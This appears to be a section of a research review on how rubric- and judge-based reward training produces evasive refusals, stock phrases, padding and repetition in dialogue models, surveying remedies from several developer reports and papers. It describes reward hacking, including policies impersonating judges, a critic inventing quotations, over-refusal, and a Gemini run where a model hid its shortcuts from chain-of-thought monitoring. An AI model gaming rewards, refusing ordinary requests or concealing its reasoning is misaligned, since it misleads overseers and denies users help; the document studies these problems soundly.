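Reinforcement learning on an LLM judge's rubric scores is becoming the default method for open-ended tasks, according to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), so developers' reports on their own models may describe its side effects. These reports cover large systems in everyday use, but developers usually change many things at once and publish few controlled comparisons, so it is often hard to tell what caused or removed a habit. None of the rewards in these reports scores consistency with a persona, though some share the main weakness of rewards that do.

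### Evasion rewarded by harmlessness labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's earlier assistants became evasive, often refusing controversial questions with canned replies such as "I can't answer that". After one objectionable message, they could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

The cause was mostly the labels. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant into harmful replies and compared pairs of replies for harmlessness. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so it tended to win. A preference model trained to predict these choices then rewarded the assistant for refusing. The workers rated helpfulness in separate conversations, so their labels gave the assistant little reason to engage with a provocative question. Like a contradiction check, the harmlessness labels counted only faults, so an empty reply could score well.

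Constitutional AI replaced human labels for harmlessness in two stages. First, a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful replies according to written principles, and Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. Then a language model compared pairs of replies, using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. Under one principle, it chose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Anthropic trained the preference model that supplied the reward on about 183,000 of these comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

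Bai and colleagues report that the resulting 52-billion-parameter assistant was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections, but they don't give a count. For their new evaluations, they told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Under these instructions, the harmlessness rating of an assistant trained on the old labels fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that this assistant was becoming increasingly evasive, as one would expect if the reward favoured refusals and training kept optimising for that reward.

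The judge, the criteria and the starting model all changed together, so the result doesn't show that an AI judge is less likely than a person to reward evasion. The new criteria favored replies a wise and friendly person would give, and such a person doesn't normally answer "I can't answer that". The new starting model had learned from rewritten replies that were rarely evasive. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have worked just as well.

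### Boilerplate after too much training

When Bai and colleagues trained for too long with the new method, the assistant became overly harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to most provocative prompts. In one sample, someone asks whether white people are superior to other races. The assistant clearly rejects the idea, then tells the person, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The reply is formulaic, but it does answer the question.

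Bai and colleagues describe this as over-optimisation of the proxy, but don't test why the model came to overuse these phrases. A plausible explanation is that a kind sentence makes almost any reply to a hostile prompt look a little less harmful. Like the reward model behind the counselling replies that began with "Okay", the preference model scores one reply at a time, so it can't detect overuse.

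Bai and colleagues tried several remedies. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive replies, and they used many principles instead of one. They also made the labels less confident. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its stated preference was nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so they limited it to between 40% and 60%.

This limit has a large effect on the reward. In the usual preference model, the difference between two replies' scores is the log-odds that the first one wins. A 99% preference means a difference of ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, while a 60% preference means ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Pushing a favoured feature to an extreme therefore raises the reward much less. Bai and colleagues found that models trained without the limit learned to give more extreme replies. However, they judged the remedies mainly by reading samples and don't report how often the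 stock phrases appeared before and after.

### Rewarding safety and helpfulness together

OpenAI later changed the reward itself. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending largely on the user's apparent intent. In one example, o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework component remotely, but refused a slightly reworded request for the same information.

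The new method scores the reply instead. One reward model gives it a safety score *s* from 0 to 1, another gives it a helpfulness score *h* from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

Helpfulness includes offering safe alternatives or explaining a refusal clearly. With some invented scores, three replies to a dangerous request might compare like this:

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
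|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last two replies would tie if they were scored only on safety, much as Ruth's specific answer and her remark about pets tie on a contradiction check. Multiplying the safety score by a helpfulness score breaks the tie without letting a helpful but unsafe reply win.

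Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two models that differed only in their safety training, which makes this the best-controlled comparison among the developers' reports. A reasoning model graded replies to about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on safety-related topics. It rated the helpfulness of safe replies from 1 to 4, with 1 for a bare refusal and 3 for a partial answer or concrete alternatives. The average rating rose by more than one point on malicious prompts but only slightly on benign and ambiguous ones, presumably because there were fewer refusals to replace.

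Human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader. They compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy, and found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of cases and the old model's in 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% of the old model's. The helpfulness gap between GPT-5 and o3 was similar, at 56% to 32%, but those two models differ in many other ways.

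The controlled comparison still combines two changes. The new model was trained with the new reward and also fine-tuned on examples of direct answers, safe partial answers, and refusals with alternatives. The fine-tuning alone might account for some of the improvement.

A higher helpfulness rating also doesn't rule out formulaic refusals. GPT-5's published answer to the firework question consists of an apology, a reason, a bulleted list of general advice and two offers of further help. This is more useful than "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", but a model could use the same outline for every risky request. Yuan and colleagues measured safety and helpfulness, but they didn't measure how similar the refusals were in wording or structure.

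### Rules against known habits

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used an LLM judge more broadly. *Kimi K2*, its announcement of the trillion-parameter model of that name, gives research reports as an example of work that can't be checked automatically the way maths or code can. For such tasks, the model judged its own output. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), the model first learned to judge from existing preference data. One copy then compared pairs of replies written by another copy, using rubrics for qualities such as clarity and relevance.

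The *Kimi K2* technical report (2025) describes rules added to prevent reward hacking. A reply must not open by praising the user or the question, or explain why it is a good reply. Both habits can raise a judge's score without improving the answer. The second resembles the self-praise in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

The report acknowledges that its rubrics may favour confident-sounding replies, even when a question is ambiguous, and attributes this partly to a ban on disclaimers and hedging. A rule that stops a model from using "I might be wrong" to avoid a clear answer can also stop it from expressing real doubt. If a judge applied such a rule to Ruth, and someone asked about a year her persona doesn't cover, an invented memory might score higher than "I honestly don't remember", although the second answer could be more believable from a retired nurse.

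Benchmarks don't clearly show whether the rules prevented stock replies. Kimi K2 scored 85.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, compared with 68.5% for Claude Opus 4. But an LLM judges that test too, and the policy that learned to refuse requests in Liu and colleagues' experiment scored even higher. Human votes are better evidence. In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena website, based on more than 3,000 votes in blind comparisons. People evidently liked its replies, but a voter who sees a single pair of replies can't tell whether the model repeats the same phrases across conversations.

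### Penalising repetition in role-play

Kuaishou, a Chinese video and games company, trained small models to play game characters. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that was first fine-tuned to imitate conversations in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters. After this stage, the model sometimes copied earlier lines word for word, and its replies tended to get longer as a conversation went on. No judge had rewarded either habit, so when a dialogue model repeats itself after reinforcement learning, the repetition may come from the earlier fine-tuning.

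Kuaishou then used GRPO with three automatic checks and no LLM judge. A reply earns 1 if it passes all three and 0 otherwise:

- its formatting is correct
- its spoken part is between 1 and 100 characters long
- none of its sentences is too similar to one of the character's earlier sentences.

The last check compares the pairs of adjacent letters in two sentences, ignoring spaces. It divides the number of distinct pairs the sentences share by the number that appear in either, and the reply fails if the result is above 0.4. "Fern is getting old" and "Fern is getting ill" share 12 of 18 pairs, or 0.67. If Ruth said the first and later the second, she would get no reward, even though her dog's illness is new information.

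The check ignores sentences shorter than five characters, so a persona that answers every question with "Yes" would pass. A persona that produces a new pleasantry each time would also pass, because the reward doesn't measure whether a reply answers the question.

The table compares the 8-billion-parameter model's scores before and after reinforcement learning, on a 100-point scale. The second pair of columns gives scores for characters from the game's own world, averaged over five runs.

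| | General, before | General, after | Game characters, before | Game characters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 85.2 | 94.9 | 88.1 | 98.0 |
| Character consistency | 86.2 | 86.0 | 90.9 | 90.6 |
| Memory consistency | 82.4 | 80.5 | 75.0 | 68.8 |

Diversity rose by about ten points, as expected when the reward penalises similar sentences. Character consistency hardly changed, so the model could vary its wording without losing the character. Memory consistency fell in both tests, and a smaller model with 4 billion parameters also dropped from 73.2 to 67.5 in the general test. Avoiding earlier wording might make it harder for a model to restate earlier facts. The drop could also be noise, since the score for game characters had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs after training, and the smaller model's score for those characters rose.

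### Leaving out what the scorer penalises

Google reported an accident that concerns omission rather than stock phrases. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's safety work on the model, including its analysis of a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, according to the passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

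During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scorer couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

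If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were roughly 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. The number the model mentioned therefore fell only from 89 to about 80, or 10%. This is much less than 61%, so the model may also have become briefer or less explicit about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

Google isn't the only developer to have made this kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises similar incidents at Anthropic, and warns that they can make a model's misbehaviour harder to notice or interpret. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.)

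The incentive resembles the one behind evasion. A model can avoid a penalty that depends on what it writes about a subject by writing less about it, whether or not anything else improves. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the booking assistant likewise switched to diversions once a filter removed its lies from the training data.

Two important differences are that Google's model was still doing what it stopped disclosing, and that the lost statements were true and useful to the developer. A contradiction check is meant to penalise statements that conflict with others, so when Ruth drops a false claim about her past, the fault is gone. Her vagueness may make her dull, but it doesn't usually conceal anything.

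The two cases are most alike when a character has already contradicted herself. Suppose someone asks Ruth how she drove to Whitby on Sunday if she never learned to drive. If she replies, "Sorry, I meant my neighbour drove me," she fails a strict line-to-line check because the reply conflicts with what she said about Sunday. If she changes the subject to the weather in Whitby, she passes. Training on this score would then teach the model to leave the contradiction in place, when a believable person would clear it up.

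## Experiments that change the reward

If an unwanted behavior disappears when researchers remove one part of a reward, that part probably helped cause it. Adding a term gives weaker evidence, because a penalty can also suppress behavior that has another cause. For example, Kuaishou's similarity threshold worked against copying that its role-play model had learned before reinforcement learning. Mesgar and colleagues' sub-rewards are more informative, because repetition rose sharply when the persona term was used alone.

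Newer experiments change the reward in other ways. None of them starts from a pure consistency score, so any estimate of how well each remedy would prevent evasion under such a score is partly guesswork.

### Comparing a reply with a real person's

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a particular user's next message, either in a chat with an AI assistant or on Reddit. The model received some of the user's earlier messages and a persona that another model had written from them. A much larger Qwen judge then compared the model's reply with the real one and rated from 1 to 7 which of them the user had written. A score of 1 favours the real reply, 7 favours the model's, and 4 is a tie. If *s* is the score, the reward is

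$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

The cap at 5 means the model earns no extra reward for seeming far more human than the actual human. Wang and colleagues added it because this kind of reward hacking had occurred in their preliminary runs. The cap still leaves a small incentive to overshoot, since a tie earns 0.50 and a score of 5 earns 0.67.

They compared this reward with one for similarity to the real reply, starting from the same fine-tuned model. People then tried to pick out the real reply from each pair. The table gives the share of 600 judgments in which they picked the model's reply instead:

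| | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The Turing reward had a clear advantage only in chat, where people picked the model's reply as the real one more often than chance. The similarity reward also did far better than the judge-based reward in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, where the judge-trained models won no comparisons. Wang and colleagues' similarity judge penalised unsupported content and Gandhi and colleagues' completeness score did not, though the judges and datasets also differed.

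Neither reward seems to have made the replies more generic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each reply's specificity, meaning how closely it engaged with the conversation and how well it fitted the user's past behaviour. Training on either reward raised this score above the fine-tuned model's, and in chat the model trained on the Turing reward scored higher than the real users. A length penalty may have helped by discouraging brief, empty remarks, since it was two to three times as steep for replies that were too short as for replies that were too long.

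Comparing the model's reply with a real one should therefore discourage evasion whenever the real person gave a proper answer. It is less suited to catching formulaic replies, because the judge reads only one pair at a time. Another drawback, shared with likelihood training, is that the method needs real replies. Ruth is fictional, so a developer would have to find a retired nurse to answer for her, or at least someone who could write convincingly as one.

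### Rewarding naturalness and coverage together

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play people who bring a task to an AI assistant. The reward for a whole conversation is

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \times (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

The quality term is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions or an earlier message word for word, or starts acting as the assistant. Coverage is the share of the task's details that the simulator conveys, as scored by an LLM judge. The termination term rewards ending the conversation once everything has come up and penalises ending it too early.

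A simulator could earn full coverage by paraphrasing its instructions, much as a character can recite its persona. Gul and colleagues therefore gave the simulator only an abstract version of the task and gave the judge the detailed list. This wouldn't work directly for persona facts, because a model that hasn't been given the fact that Ruth has two dogs can't be expected to mention them. A developer could instead give the model the whole persona and hide the list of points that a good answer to each question should include.

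The naturalness reward comes from a small classifier that estimates whether the user's messages came from a real person. In early experiments with a classifier trained only once, the simulator maximised this reward within 75 steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns. Gul and colleagues then retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's recent output.

Before reinforcement learning, 18.6% of the simulator's turns were empty, meaning they conveyed no part of the task. Afterwards 4.3% were, compared with 6.9% for real users. Both before and after training, about a third of its turns only repeated earlier information, which is close to the rate for real users. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a dialogue model less evasive, at least when the reward depends on what the model conveys.

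The next table shows the results of changing the reward. A conversation passes as human if at least one of three detectors rates it as more likely human than not. It is valid if it also ends properly, meets the quality conditions and covers at least 80% of the task.

| Reward | Coverage | Passes as human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| Full reward | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
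| No naturalness term | 90.4% | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Classifier trained only once | 88.7% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| LLM judge rates naturalness from 1 to 5 | 91.6% | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| LLM judge picks the real conversation | 92.8% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| No coverage or termination term | 89.8% | 81.2% | 19.0% |

A naturalness reward from an LLM judge or a fixed classifier was worse than no naturalness reward. Coverage stayed high without the coverage term, so the term's effect is harder to assess. Gul and colleagues suggest that the classifier encouraged coverage in its place. The classifier could see the task, and real users nearly always convey theirs, so it probably learned to treat an incomplete conversation as fake.

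The pass rate may overstate how natural the final simulator is, because fooling one detector is enough to pass. The strictest detector, which was trained separately on each simulator's output, gave the fine-tuned model's conversations an average 25.3% probability of being real, but gave the final simulator's only 9.4%. A second detector, trained on all the simulators, also rated the final one lower. Only Pangram, a commercial detector, rated it higher. Reinforcement learning probably introduced recognisable patterns of its own, even though it made empty turns less common.

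An LLM judge that picks the real conversation is close to the Turing reward, yet it worked badly here. Wang and colleagues used a cap and a length penalty, which might explain the difference. They also tested differently. Their human judges read one reply from the model, while Gul and colleagues' detectors read all of a user's messages in a conversation, and two of those detectors had been trained on thousands of other examples. A reward could make single replies convincing and still leave a pattern that shows only across many replies.

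### Scoring replies side by side

A judge that scores one reply at a time can give the same reply different scores. In *CPO*, a study of role-play training, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a reply that scores 0.8 on one attempt and 0.7 or 0.9 on others. GRPO magnifies this noise when the replies in a group are similar, because it divides by the standard deviation of their scores, which is then small. The paper's method, comparative policy optimization, has the judge score all 16 replies to a prompt together, relative to one another.

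Judging replies in groups raised the correlation with human ratings by 15–25%, depending on the judge. The gains from training were smaller. On CharacterEval, a role-play benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 3.29 before reinforcement learning, 3.30 after ordinary GRPO and 3.36 after CPO. A 14-billion-parameter version scored 3.38 both before training and after CPO. The benchmark's diversity score rose from 2.90 to 3.07 for the smaller model and fell from 3.04 to 2.99 for the larger one, so CPO didn't reliably make replies more varied.

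A judge that compares replies side by side might mark down Ruth's remark about pets, which looks much emptier next to the answer about Fern than it does alone. But if the judge's criteria cover only contradictions, the two replies still tie. The judge could also mark down a reply for a stock opening, unless all 16 replies in the group start the same way.

A judge can also be easier to exploit when it compares answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) showed a judge two solutions to a maths problem and rewarded the one it preferred. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that scored single solutions, because the comparing judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Ye and colleagues had to add a length penalty to stop their policy from gaining reward by writing longer replies.

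### Rewarding a random subset of criteria

If a rubric always rewards the same criteria, a policy can learn one template that satisfies several of them on every prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random share of each prompt's criteria from the reward at every training step. All replies to the same prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO could still compare them fairly.

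Qwen models were trained on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used to check the results on separate benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The best scores during training were similar with and without dropout, so the benefit came from a slower decline. Even with dropout, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without it.

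Late in training, the model without criteria dropout produced largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all its replies to science questions reached the length limit. Dropout kept the model's wording more varied. This supports the idea that a fixed set of criteria encourages formulaic replies, although dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some of them are near-duplicates. Suppose two criteria both reward a tidy layout and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped at each step. Both are dropped only 25% of the time, so a tidy template still earns some reward on 75% of steps. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole.

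Dropout is unlikely to stop evasion. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO standardises the scores, dropping a share *f* of the criteria changes a reply's expected lead over its group only by a constant factor:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lead with dropout}] = (1-f) \times \text{lead with all criteria}$$

If vague replies score higher on the full rubric, they also score higher on average across random subsets of its criteria. Dropping criteria at random adds noise to the reward, which is largest for replies that lead because of a single criterion, but it can't add a criterion the rubric lacks. Dropout can't be applied to a score that only checks for contradictions, because that score has just one criterion.

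### Requiring every sentence to be necessary

Rubrics that reward a reply for what it includes tend to produce padding. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this with a reward called FORK. An LLM grader splits a reply into units of about one sentence and decides which criteria each unit helps satisfy. Each criterion has one point of credit, shared equally among the units that address it, so repetition earns nothing extra. The grader then sets a threshold, and units whose total credit reaches it count as necessary.

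Precision *P* is the share of units that are both necessary and factually correct. Recall *R* is the weighted share of criteria that the reply satisfies. The reward combines them as

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where a larger β gives more weight to recall. With β = 1 this is the harmonic mean, which Kim and colleagues also used in their interviews of persona agents.

Suppose two criteria apply when someone asks Ruth about pets: she should say which pets she has, and she should tell the person something about one of them. If the grader accepts the detail about Fern as correct, four possible replies score as follows:

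| Reply | Precision | Recall | FORK (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, two dogs. Fern is fourteen and going deaf." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Yes, two dogs." | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| "Yes, two dogs. Fern is fourteen and going deaf. I live in Leeds. I used to be a nurse." | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Pets bring so much to a home, don't they?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding precision alone would score the first two replies equally, so it would curb padding but might also teach Ruth to say less. Rewarding recall alone would let her recite her persona after every answer. The combined reward discourages both behaviors and gives the evasive remark a score of zero.

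Ryu and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions. GPT-5.4 evaluated the results, and one measure was how often it chose each version's reply over the original model's.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Recall only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

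Adding a precision term to the reward removed most of the extra length and kept most of the gain in recall. This is good evidence that rewarding recall without precision caused the padding, and it fits the earlier result that a relevance term improved factual answers.

How the two scores are combined also matters. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean with a simple average of precision and recall, recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2% and precision rose slightly, to 55.3%. An average lets high precision make up for missing content. A reply with 10% recall and 100% precision scores 0.55, the same as a reply with 60% recall and 50% precision. Under the harmonic mean, the first scores 0.18 and the second 0.55.

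FORK looks like a promising remedy for evasion, as long as the criteria require an answer to the question. The correctness rule could cause problems for a fictional character, though. A strict grader might reject Fern's age as unsupported because Ruth's persona doesn't mention it. FORK also does little about stock phrasing, since sentences can be necessary and correct and still all follow the same pattern.

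### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained one model to play both Alice, who solves a maths problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, *r*, and Bob's is 1 − *r*.

Without Bob, the critic, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while her reward kept rising. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

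Training with the critic, Bob, also prevented Alice from learning to insert formulaic comments that impersonated him or the judge. When she trained alone, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. She still took mathematical shortcuts when she trained with Bob.

Bob found ways to exploit the judge too. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he rarely did so by late training. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left him less room to explain a subtle error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare Bob's intended role to a highly motivated defence attorney's. They accept that Bob may lie, because only Alice's first answer matters after training, but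 acknowledge that his bold type and capital letters looked like judge hacking.

This work did not include any tests on dialogue. A critic could point out that Ruth named no pets when asked about them, which would help if the judge also had to check that she answered the question. If the judge looked only for contradictions, a critic might make evasion worse, because Bob, the critic, would earn reward by persuading the judge that a line conflicts with the persona, and "Fern is fourteen" is easier to challenge than a general remark about pets. In a version with a weaker judge, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solutions. A critic would also need to see Ruth's replies in other conversations to catch formulaic ones.

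### The cost of extra terms

Rubric Dropout changes one line of the reward function and adds no judge calls, but most of the other methods need more compute or are harder to set up. With a critic, only about half of each training batch improved Alice's solutions, and Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. FORK requires the grader to split each reply, match it to the criteria and check its facts. It also adds a weight, β, that needs tuning. Recall was highest at β = 1.25, and raising β to 2 lowered precision without improving recall.

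An extra requirement can also backfire. Kenton and colleagues asked Alice to write numbered steps of limited length, which should have made her work easier to check. Her accuracy peaked lower than without the requirement and then fell faster. Gandhi and colleagues' length reward stopped some tricks but led to others. A new term to prevent evasion could also backfire, and it would remove one way to detect the problem. For example, if the reward includes a count of checkable statements, that count is no longer an independent measure of whether Ruth's answers have any substance.
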